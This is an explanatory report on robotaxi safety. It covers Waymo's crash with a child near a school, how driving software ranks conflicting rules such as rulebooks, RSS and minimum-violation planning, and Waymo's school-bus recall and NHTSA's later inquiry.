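Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that avoiding a crash takes more than reacting quickly. He thinks Waymo's claim rests on NIEON or a similar model, and says such a model measures what happens once the child is visible but leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more carefully.

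Koopman holds autonomous cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the risks in view. He says a child appearing between stopped cars outside a school is not an exotic event but "a Friday at school dropoff." He applies the same reasoning to a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver might have slowed down or moved over after noticing that someone had just parked. Koopman accepts that outsiders don't know whether either car had adjusted its driving, but he sees no reason to credit the companies with caution they haven't claimed.

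*OnCue* (2026), a study of simulated road users hidden from view, provides some evidence that a car's starting speed can determine whether it must prepare before a hidden person appears. The study separates "reactive" cases, in which a reference car can still act safely after the person appears, from "anticipatory" ones, in which it has to prepare earlier. When the researchers reduced the reference car's desired speed to 0.8 of the limit, 47.0% to 79.5% of the anticipatory cases stayed anticipatory, depending on the group, and nearly all the others became reactive. Fewer than 0.5% of the reactive cases changed category. So a crash that looks unavoidable from one approach speed may be avoidable from a slightly lower one. However, these were simulations, and the Waymo car was already at about 0.7 of the posted limit.

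Waymo has responded publicly by repeating the comparison. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that Senator Ted Cruz raised the crash at a Senate hearing on 4 February. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the company's analysis found its car had caused less harm than a human driver would have. His answer doesn't address what the car should have done before the girl appeared.

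Kusano and colleagues present their method as one of many that Waymo uses, and as a test of how the software responds to other people's surprising actions. Such a test can be sound without measuring caution. The problem arose when Waymo used this kind of comparison to judge a whole crash.

Crash rates are a second possible reply, because they count every collision, whether the cause was slow reactions or too little caution. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, says that Waymo's cars have had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers over the same mileage on comparable roads. The analysis is Waymo's own, but if it is roughly right, the cars are unlikely to be generally reckless around pedestrians. However, an average over 170 million miles (the Eno Center for Transportation's figure for Waymo's crash data) is little evidence about school streets at 8:30 in the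 morning, because they make up a tiny share of the total.

Real human drivers may also be less careful than Koopman's. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. That is a fair reason to think the girl was better off meeting a Waymo than one of those drivers. But Waymo chose to compare its car with a fully attentive human, who would presumably also have noticed the school.

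A better reference driver would choose its own approach speed. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises two other well-known benchmark models for being rule-based and covering interactions between only one to three road users. It proposes learning a model from a large set of recorded human driving. Such a model could show how fast people drive past a school at drop-off time, but if many of them speed, it will learn to speed too, so someone would still have to decide which drivers count as careful.

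### How much slower would have been enough?

The next calculation comes from neither Waymo nor the investigators. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to about 6 before it reached the girl. The highest speed from which it could have stopped completely in the same distance is

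√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

A car travelling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, would have stopped with about 40 centimetres to spare. The margin would be slightly larger in practice, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes engage. If the real impact speed was below 6 mph, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time is a little above 15.9 mph.

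A human could have made up for slower reactions by driving more slowly. Assuming response times of 0.3 seconds for the robotaxi and 0.6 for the human, a human driving at about 13 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. So driving 4 mph slower would have helped more than the computer's faster reaction.

These figures assume constant deceleration, although brakes take time to reach full force. They also ignore that a slower car would have reached the girl's path later. She came from the robotaxi's left and was near its right headlight at the impact, so she had almost finished crossing in front of it. Covering the last 40 feet at 15 mph instead of 17 takes 0.2 seconds longer, which might have been enough for her to get clear even if the car hadn't braked. In another case, the same delay could cause a collision, because a faster car would have passed before the child stepped out.

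The calculation can't show exactly what would have happened that day. The general case for slowing down is stronger, because at any given distance a slower car is more likely to stop in time and hits less hard if it doesn't.

### Tying speed to what is hidden

One traditional rule is that a driver should be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. If t is the response time, a the deceleration and d the visible distance, the speed v has to satisfy

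vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With t = 0.3 seconds and a = 7 m/s², a car that can see 20 metres ahead may travel at up to 33 mph, while one that can see 10 metres is limited to 22 mph. This limit works for bends, hill crests and fog. It wouldn't necessarily have helped in Santa Monica, where the danger came from the side. A car may be able to see 100 metres along its own lane but not into a gap between two vehicles just ahead.

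The rule therefore has to cover anyone who might come out of such a gap. Suppose the edge of the hiding place is y metres to the side of the car's path, and a hidden person could move at u metres per second. Once visible, they reach the path in y/u seconds. The worst case is when the car is vy/u metres away at that moment, so that both arrive together. If the car is further away, it has more room to stop, and if it is closer, its front gets past first, though the person could still run into its side. To be able to stop in the worst case, the car needs

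vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vy/u, which simplifies to v ≤ 2a(y/u − t).

| Sideways distance to the hiding place | Top speed if a child might run out at 3 m/s | Top speed if an adult might walk out at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 mph | 11 mph |
| 1.5 m | 6 mph | 22 mph |
| 2 m | 11 mph | 32 mph |
| 3 m | 22 mph | 53 mph |

This rule is very strict. If the queue on 24th Street was 1.5 metres from the robotaxi's path, the rule would have required 6 mph, even though a car doing 15 mph would probably have stopped for this particular girl. The table also shows that moving over by half a metre allows a car to go 11 mph instead of 6 while protecting a running child equally well.

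Engineers can program a less extreme version. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based "expert" that demonstrates good driving around hidden pedestrians. The expert brakes to a safe speed before reaching the hidden area and holds that speed. If a pedestrian emerges, it stops until they are 1.5 metres past the centre of its route, waits another half second, and then speeds up gently.

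Each of these scenes is paired with one in which nobody emerges. The expert slows down the same way in both, and speeds up again only after passing the point where someone could have crossed. A learned planner that saw only scenes with a pedestrian might learn to brake only when somebody appears. The empty scenes train it to slow down for the hidden area itself.

### The cost of caution at every parked car

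Slowing down for a single parked van delays a car only slightly. A car that brakes from 25 mph to 11 mph at 2 m/s², holds that speed for 5 metres and accelerates back to 25 mph at 1.5 m/s² loses about two and a half seconds.

On a street lined with parked cars, a car that slows for one gap between them reaches the next before it has regained its speed, so it has to stay slow for the whole block. A 400-metre block takes 36 seconds at 25 mph, 81 seconds at 11 mph and about 150 seconds at 6 mph. The street also carries less traffic. If each car takes up 7 metres, including the space it leaves at a standstill, and follows the car ahead by a further 1.5 seconds, a lane can carry about 1,700 cars an hour at 25 mph, 1,250 at 11 mph and 900 at 6 mph. Junctions usually limit city traffic before the lanes do, so the loss may be smaller. A robotaxi crawling past every parked car would also tempt drivers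 behind it to overtake, sometimes across the path of the pedestrian it was slowing down for.

A more practical rule would account for how likely someone is to emerge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out of one gap in 100,000 on an ordinary street, but one in 1,000 outside a school at drop-off time. If the car spends two and a half seconds slowing down at each gap, that adds up to about 69 hours for each child who appears on the ordinary street, and about 42 minutes outside the school. A developer could reasonably have the car slow down outside the school but not on the ordinary street.

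The engineer then has to define when the higher probability applies. A rule based only on the map and the posted limit would have let the robotaxi speed up 40 feet before the spot where it hit the girl. Children on the pavement, a crossing guard and a line of cars outside a school are better evidence, but the engineer has to define each one and set a threshold for it, and on some mornings none of them will be present.

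Koopman suggests that Waymo arguably should have taken the simpler option of avoiding school scenarios altogether. That would mean narrowing the operational design domain at certain hours. But the robotaxi was on that street because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. If Waymo refused such trips, many passengers would presumably arrive in cars driven by people, some of whom speed.

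## How does driving code choose between rules that conflict?

A car that follows a rule to slow down at every gap between parked cars breaks the rule to keep up with traffic. Conflicts like this are part of ordinary driving. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a web page from the automotive supplier Aptiv, gives two more examples. A car may have to stop at a green light because someone is jaywalking, and a double-parked truck may force it to cross a solid lane marking.

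The main methods for settling such conflicts can give different answers to the same problem. In an example with invented numbers, a car can brake in its lane and hit some debris, or swerve across a lane line and miss it. There is an indistinct shape in the next lane, and the planner estimates a 0.02 chance of hitting a child there. Engineers have set penalties of 30 for hitting the debris, 5 for crossing the line and 1,000 for hitting a child.

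### Taking the first rule that applies

The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) includes a state machine that a research car called IARA used just for pedestrians at crosswalks. When the conditions for two different states hold at once, the code needs an order in which to test them, and the simplest choice is to act on the first one that holds:

```
IF        a person is in the next lane   THEN brake
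ELSE IF   debris is ahead                THEN swerve
ELSE                                          follow the lane
```

The code's first line, about the person, protects the child only if the car counts the shape as a person. That condition can only be true or false, so an engineer has to decide how sure the car must be. If the cut-off is 50%, a 2% chance counts as "no person" and the car swerves. If the cut-off is 1%, the car brakes, but it will also brake for many shadows. The code doesn't use the costs of 30, 5 and 1,000 in either case.

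State machines also become hard to change as they grow. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) compares each transition to a Goto statement, an instruction that makes a program jump to a different line. Engineers who add or remove a state may have to recheck many existing transitions. Ten states allow up to 90 transitions, and 20 states allow up to 380. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* adds that the car's choice of behaviour becomes hard to explain, even when engineers nest small state machines inside larger ones.

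One successor is the arbitration graph, which engineers first developed for robot soccer. It arranges behaviours in a tree, and each branching point has its own method of choosing between the options below it. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) gives an example in which the top of the tree uses a fixed priority order, while the urban driving part compares penalty scores for its options.

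### Adding up the costs

With a weighted sum, braking has a penalty of 30 and swerving has a penalty of 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25, so the car swerves towards what may be a child to avoid debris.

Even when the code does the arithmetic correctly, the weights imply a trade-off that the engineers may never have considered. If the penalty is 30 for hitting debris and 1,000 for hitting a child, the code treats hitting the debris as equal to a 3% chance of hitting a child. Few people would agree to that trade-off if it were described to them this way, though the two weights look safe enough in a settings file.

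Raising the weight on hitting the child above 1,250 makes the car brake, but the same weight applies everywhere, including behind a double-parked truck. Suppose passing the truck carries a 0.0001 chance of hitting someone and a penalty of 5 for crossing the line, while waiting carries a penalty of 1 per second. If the planner looks eight seconds ahead, the penalty for waiting is 8. With a weight of 1,000, the penalty for passing is 5.1, so the car goes. With a weight of 100,000, it is 15, so the car waits, and it will make the same choice each time it plans again.

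Any weight between 1,250 and 30,000 gives a sensible answer in both scenes. In a third scene, the car faces the same debris, but the chance of hitting a child is 0.0005. If the engineers want it to brake there too, they need a weight above 50,000, so no single weight works for all three. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret, and the effort of tuning them as the method's main drawback.

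A weighted sum of penalties also can't select some compromises, whatever the weights. A car might have three ways past a parked van. Staying fully in the lane gets a penalty of 10 for passing too close and 0 for crossing the line, moving fully over gets 0 and 10, and moving partly over gets 6 and 6. An engineer might well prefer to move partly over, but no pair of weights gives that option the lowest total. With equal weights, for example, the totals are 10, 10 and 12.

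Some scoring systems add a condition that can override the sum. According to *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), the planner benchmark nuPlan combines progress, comfort and time to collision into one score, but reduces it to zero if the car causes a collision. This works for scoring a finished simulation, but a planner on the road has to choose before anyone knows whether there will be a collision.

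### Ranking the rules

Lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose the engineers rank harm to people first, then damage to property, then progress, then staying in the lane. The planner first compares braking and swerving on harm to people, where braking scores 0 and swerving scores 0.02. It chooses braking because the score is lower, and it never compares the two on the rest of the list. It would still choose braking if hitting the debris cost 30,000. The engineers don't have to tune any weights, and the result agrees with the German ethics commission's rule on damage to property.

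The same strictness keeps the car behind the double-parked truck until the truck leaves, however long that takes. Passing carries a 0.0001 risk of injury and waiting carries none, so waiting ranks higher on the top rule and progress doesn't affect the choice. Almost any movement carries some risk to someone, so a car that followed this ranking literally would rarely move.

Halder and colleagues show that a tiny difference on the top rule can decide the choice. Lower scores are better, so an option that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next one beats an option that scores 3.006 and 2. The 0.001 difference on the top rule could easily be sensor noise, yet it overrides the much larger difference on the second rule.

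### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible kind of ranking, developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the car's path and the movements of everyone else in the scene.

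How a rule scores violations matters most when the car has to break it. If a 45 km/h speed-limit rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed the limit has no reason to do so only slightly or briefly. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid the collision. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

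A rulebook also allows engineers to leave some rules unranked against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if x does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four trajectories for a car approaching an obstacle.

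| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d (longer than c) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rulebook ranks avoiding blockage highest and keeping the path short lowest. The rules on clearance and lane keeping are in between, with no ranking between them. Trajectory a ranks below all the others because it is blocked, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. Trajectory b is better than c on lane keeping but worse on clearance, so the rulebook doesn't rank either above the other.

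A regulator might want to let manufacturers choose between conflicting rules, but the car's code has to resolve the conflict, so developers rank every rule. When the nuTonomy team ran its planner with clearance ranked first, the car crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

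If two rules have equal rank, developers may still weight their scores and add them together. In one study, including a penalty for turning changed where the car moved over before a junction.

A consistent ranking can still have questionable priorities. In another test, the team made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the team ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which avoided blame but made the impact faster.

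### Ignoring very small risks

A car can escape from behind the double-parked truck if the top rule ignores risks below some threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule its own measure of risk and its own threshold. The violation score is then only the excess:

score = max(risk − threshold, 0).

A threshold of 0.001 gives a sensible answer in both scenes. Passing the truck scores 0 for harm to people, the same as waiting, so the tie is broken using the lower-ranked rules. The car passes because progress ranks above staying in the lane. If the engineers had reversed that order, it would wait. For the debris, swerving scores 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019 and braking scores 0, so the car brakes.

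The threshold fails when the perception system underestimates the risk to a real child. Suppose a child is about to step out from behind the truck, but the system puts the chance of hitting anyone at only 0.0005. That is below the threshold, so the planner treats the street as empty. Strict lexicographic order would keep the car waiting even at that probability.

A risk threshold that looks strict for one manoeuvre may be far too loose for a fleet. If each pass of a double-parked truck carries a 0.0001 risk of hitting someone, a fleet that makes 10,000 passes will hit one person on average. A threshold of 0.001 would allow ten times as many. A developer would therefore need a much lower threshold, and would have to trust the system's estimates of very small probabilities, with few real cases to check them against.

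Wongpiromsarn works through an example with a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows, because they think it is yielding. The probabilities in the example are illustrative.

| Action | Chance of hitting someone | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
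| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – |
| Keep going, but move over 1 metre | 0 | – |

If the developer tolerates a collision risk of 0.001, the best action is to keep going, since that breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, the car brakes hard or moves over, depending on how far the developer lets it leave its lane. Slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. The case for slowing down near a hidden child still holds, because the child can't react to a car they haven't seen.

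The result in the example also depends heavily on how risk is measured. An average can hide rare disasters, while a worst-case measure gives a one-in-a-million event the same weight as a certain one. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is universally best, because the answer depends on the risk measure and the acceptable level of risk, both of which someone still has to choose.

### Hard limits on distance

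Another approach is to forbid certain situations outright. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving technology company Mobileye, is the best-known example. Its limits include a minimum distance behind the vehicle ahead:

d = vᵣt + ½at² + (vᵣ + at)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

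If the result is negative, d is zero. Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front vehicle's speed. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time t and then brakes at no less than b, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than B. With a gap of at least d, the rear car can stop in time even if the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can without warning.

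Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, with t = 0.3 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The required distance is 6.7 + 0.1 + 52.1 − 30.9 = 28 metres.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how a car can use such a limit. Each safety condition comes with a "proper response", such as braking, and a proof that the car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition holds. The ordinary planner drives most of the time. When the condition fails, a checker puts distance ahead of progress by overriding the planner and handing control to a simpler program that carries out the response. The planner regains control once the gap is comfortably large again.

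In the debris example, the object is stationary, so the last term of the formula is zero and the required distance is about 59 metres. If the debris falls off a truck 30 metres ahead, the car is already closer than that when the debris lands. It brakes and hits the debris, which is the right choice if there may be a child in the next lane. But the formula contains only the car and the object ahead, so the car would brake the same way even if the next lane were empty and a swerve would have missed the debris.

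*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes a sideways limit in RSS as well as the one for following distance. The sideways limit could forbid a swerve towards a child. However, the basic formulas use positions and speeds, not probabilities, so, as with the state machine, someone first has to decide whether to treat a 2% chance of a child as a child.

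The guarantee also depends on other people. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes traffic as accident-free under RSS if all vehicles comply with its rules, but children often don't follow such rules, and falling debris moves regardless of them.

Finally, the car needs accurate estimates of how well it and other vehicles can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found that varying and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. In the example above, a wet road that halves both braking figures raises the required distance from 28 to 49 metres. If the rear car is on a slippery patch and the front vehicle is on dry road, the distance is 80 metres, or 3.6 seconds of driving. If the car always left that much space, other drivers would be likely to move into it, and the car would have to drop back each time. A developer can avoid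 this by assuming better grip, but then the proof no longer covers the slippery patch.

### How conflicts multiply

Engineers could try to settle each conflict separately in advance. With 30 rules, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs that might conflict and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 groups of three. Many of these will never matter on the road, but engineers would have to work out which ones.

Checking the pairs isn't enough. Suppose three engineers each write one priority for passing parked vehicles:

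- It is better to cross a lane line than to pass too close.
- It is better to pass a little too close than to hold up traffic.
- It is better to hold up traffic than to cross a lane line.

Rules that are each defensible by themselves can together leave a car with no best option. Suppose the car comes up behind a double-parked truck and can cross the line, squeeze past or wait. The rules rank crossing above squeezing past, squeezing past above waiting, and waiting above crossing. The car's behaviour then depends on which pair the code compares first, or the car switches back and forth.

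A rulebook cannot contain such loops, because its definition requires that if rule A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. Wongpiromsarn proves that adding risk measures and thresholds does not create loops in the preferences between trajectories. A complete ranking of 30 rules therefore determines which rule takes priority in every pair or triple. The drawback is that the priority stays the same whether the car has to cross the line by 10 centimetres or drive a whole block on the wrong side of the road.

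The number of possible rule combinations grows quickly as rules are added. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, which make 105 pairs and 455 triples. They estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, which make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Halder and colleagues call listing every combination cumbersome and often intractable, so planners usually resolve such conflicts during the drive.

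### Breaking the least important rules

Least-violation planning, also called minimum-violation planning, assumes that the car sometimes can't keep every rule. The planner looks for the trajectory whose violations are least serious according to the ranking of the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes this as choosing the lesser evil, such as crossing a line to avoid an obstacle.

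*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) groups the rules into ranked classes. Its algorithm looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again. It then relaxes only the second-lowest class, then both together, and so on up the ranking until it finds a trajectory the car can drive.

In one test, the car had to get past a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It couldn't keep the required distance from both vehicles while obeying the minimum speed rule, because that distance increased with its speed. Relaxing the speed rule solved the problem, and the resulting trajectory had a violation score of 0.539 for that rule. The researchers also used the algorithm to judge a trajectory they had drawn by hand. It broke the same rule with a higher score, 0.682, so it failed.

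The search can become long, because each added class doubles the number of sets of classes the algorithm could relax. Three classes give 8 sets, the dozen priority groups that Censi and colleagues proposed would give 4,096, and 30 rules that each had their own rank would give more than a billion. The algorithm also still uses weights to decide how much to break each rule when it relaxes several together.

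Halder and colleagues avoid the long search by turning the ranking into a single number. They first sort violations into bins, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count the same, while exceeding it by 10 counts as much worse. In their example, a vehicle has broken down in the lane, and the rules rank avoiding a collision first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The best trajectory has violation scores of 0, 1 and 1 on those rules. One that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, and one that collides scores 1, 4 and 0. Read as decimal digits, these scores become 11, 50 and 140, though the actual method uses binary. The planner then only has to find the smallest number.

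Binning stops tiny differences from deciding the outcome, but it can also reverse the intended order. If one bin covered everything from 1 to 9 km/h over the limit, a car might choose the faster trajectory because it was slightly more comfortable. If engineers applied the bins to risk, the car would still be stuck behind the truck, because zero has its own bin and a risk of 0.0001 would count as worse than no risk. The example also has only one bin for collisions, which makes a scraped bumper and a fatal crash equally bad.

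Because the planner breaks rules deliberately, the researchers think a human safety operator or an automated checker should approve its choice. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A human may have time to approve a route around a broken-down vehicle, but not around debris 30 metres ahead.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines least-violation planning with risk thresholds. Starting with the highest-priority rule, the algorithm keeps every policy whose risk is below the threshold. If there are none, it keeps those that exceed the threshold by the least, allowing for a margin of error. It then moves on to the next rule. If it runs out of computing time, it can stop and give a proven limit on how far its answer may be from the best one. The tests included a simulated highway merge with rules on collisions,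 braking by the vehicle behind, headway and comfort.

That proof covers the search but not the risk estimates used in it. If the risk estimate for a real child is 0.0005, below a threshold of 0.001, the algorithm may prove that driving towards the child is optimal.

The ranking may also have to change during a drive. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that tests planners against ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above keeping to its own side of the road. Similarly, a car with weakened brakes needs to leave more space than usual. A developer can write a different rulebook for each situation, but the car then needs a rule for choosing between them. That rule also depends on a condition, such as whether the brakes are weak, which the car can misjudge just as it can misjudge whether a child is in the next lane.

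## When has one rule wrongly overridden another on real roads?

Companies rarely publish how their driving software ranks competing considerations, but a serious mistake can force them to describe one of these rankings. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a safety recall, a formal report to NHTSA of the defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy may be a software update. In two of its recalls, Waymo attributed failures at least partly to its software putting the wrong consideration first.

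### School buses and priority vehicles

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, which are flashing red lights and a small sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street when the car set off again, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

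Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, submitted on 10 December 2025. Its cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, but they also had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car waited, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

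Waymo hasn't published the code, but a simplified version with the faulty ranking would be:

```
1. IF  the car is in the way of a priority vehicle             THEN move
2. IF  a school bus has its red lights flashing or arm out     THEN stay stopped
```

Each rule is sensible alone. The mistake was to let the rule that a robotaxi shouldn't block a bus override the other when the bus wasn't about to leave. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus won't leave until its door is closed and its signals are off, so the car has no reason to move before then.

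The features for priority vehicles already existed, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software counts the car as being in the way when it estimates a more than 50% chance that the bus is about to pull out. If the old method gave 10% for a bus that was loading children and the new one gave 60%, the first rule would start to apply at stops where it never had before, even though neither the rules nor their ranking had changed.

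Engineers could easily miss this by testing the parts separately, because the ranking mattered only when both rules applied at once. Tests of the new predictions might have shown that they were more accurate on average, and tests of the school-bus rule with the old predictions would have shown the car waiting correctly.

The failure was also rare per mile. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so there was roughly one such citation for every 1.2 million miles. A trial of 100,000 miles would probably have missed the failure. The rate per stopped school bus was much higher, because most of those miles involved no stopped bus. Some violations also never led to a citation.

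Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

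NHTSA opened its investigation after a robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The robotaxi approached from a side street on the right of the bus. According to NHTSA, it stopped, steered briefly right to miss the front corner of the bus, then turned left across its front and drove down its whole left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. This would be an unusual way to yield to a bus, and NHTSA doesn't say whether the priority-vehicle features were responsible.

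Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation applies to many of the incidents. In many of the videos, he writes, the car didn't stop or visibly slow, and at least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The cars that stopped and then went generally weren't moving aside to unblock the bus.

Waymo's recall covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping", so it doesn't explain the cars that never slowed. Those cars hadn't begun to obey the school-bus rule, so they are more likely to have missed the bus's signals than to have ranked two rules wrongly. The recall also links 12 citations to the defect, while the Austin and Atlanta school districts documented 25 violations between them. Citations and documented violations aren't the same thing, but the gap could mean that some violations had a second cause.

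### What the school-bus repair changed

Waymo told NHTSA that after the update, its automated driving system no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the simplified version, the two rules swap priority. The company mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't describe them or say whether it also corrected the predictions that triggered the problem.

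Changing the ranking is probably the more reliable fix, because it works even when the predictions are wrong. It could still cause trouble in a rarer situation, such as when an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. A human driver might edge aside without passing the bus, but a car that always ranks staying stopped first would not move unless someone had written an exception for ambulances.

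The new order also helps only if the car determines that the signals are on. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a failure after the update, involving an empty Waymo car in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on the other side of an undivided road, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

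Four other cars had already passed the bus by then, and a fifth followed the Waymo. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the events of that morning suggest the rate is not low. The comparison is fair but limited, because Waymo can correct every car in its fleet within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. People can reasonably expect the company to stop making a known mistake.

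The Austin school district had counted 23 violations by January, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, which would have prevented the violations whatever their cause. Before Waymo filed the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. The district was still pressing Waymo to do so in January.

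### Did the repair work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating the fleet. A recall query is a set of questions, not a finding, but it can lead to another recall. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the filing, notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

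Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

NHTSA's "majority" of incidents could have followed the repair even if the repair made them much less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA's count runs up to the start of the query, it also includes roughly 40 school weeks after the repair. If there had been four incidents a week before the repair and one a week afterwards, 36 would have come before it and 40 after, even though the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters.

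Waymo's own reply makes this reading harder to accept. If the incidents stopped in March, as the citations reportedly did, the later incidents all fell within about 17 school weeks. They could be a majority only if the weekly rate over the winter stayed above half its earlier level. If the incidents continued after March, the lack of citations shows only that nobody issued a ticket, as nobody did for the first known event in September 2025.

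The repair didn't end the problem. That alone doesn't show that the new ranking failed, because a car that doesn't recognise the signals will pass the bus under either ranking.

### Freeway construction zones

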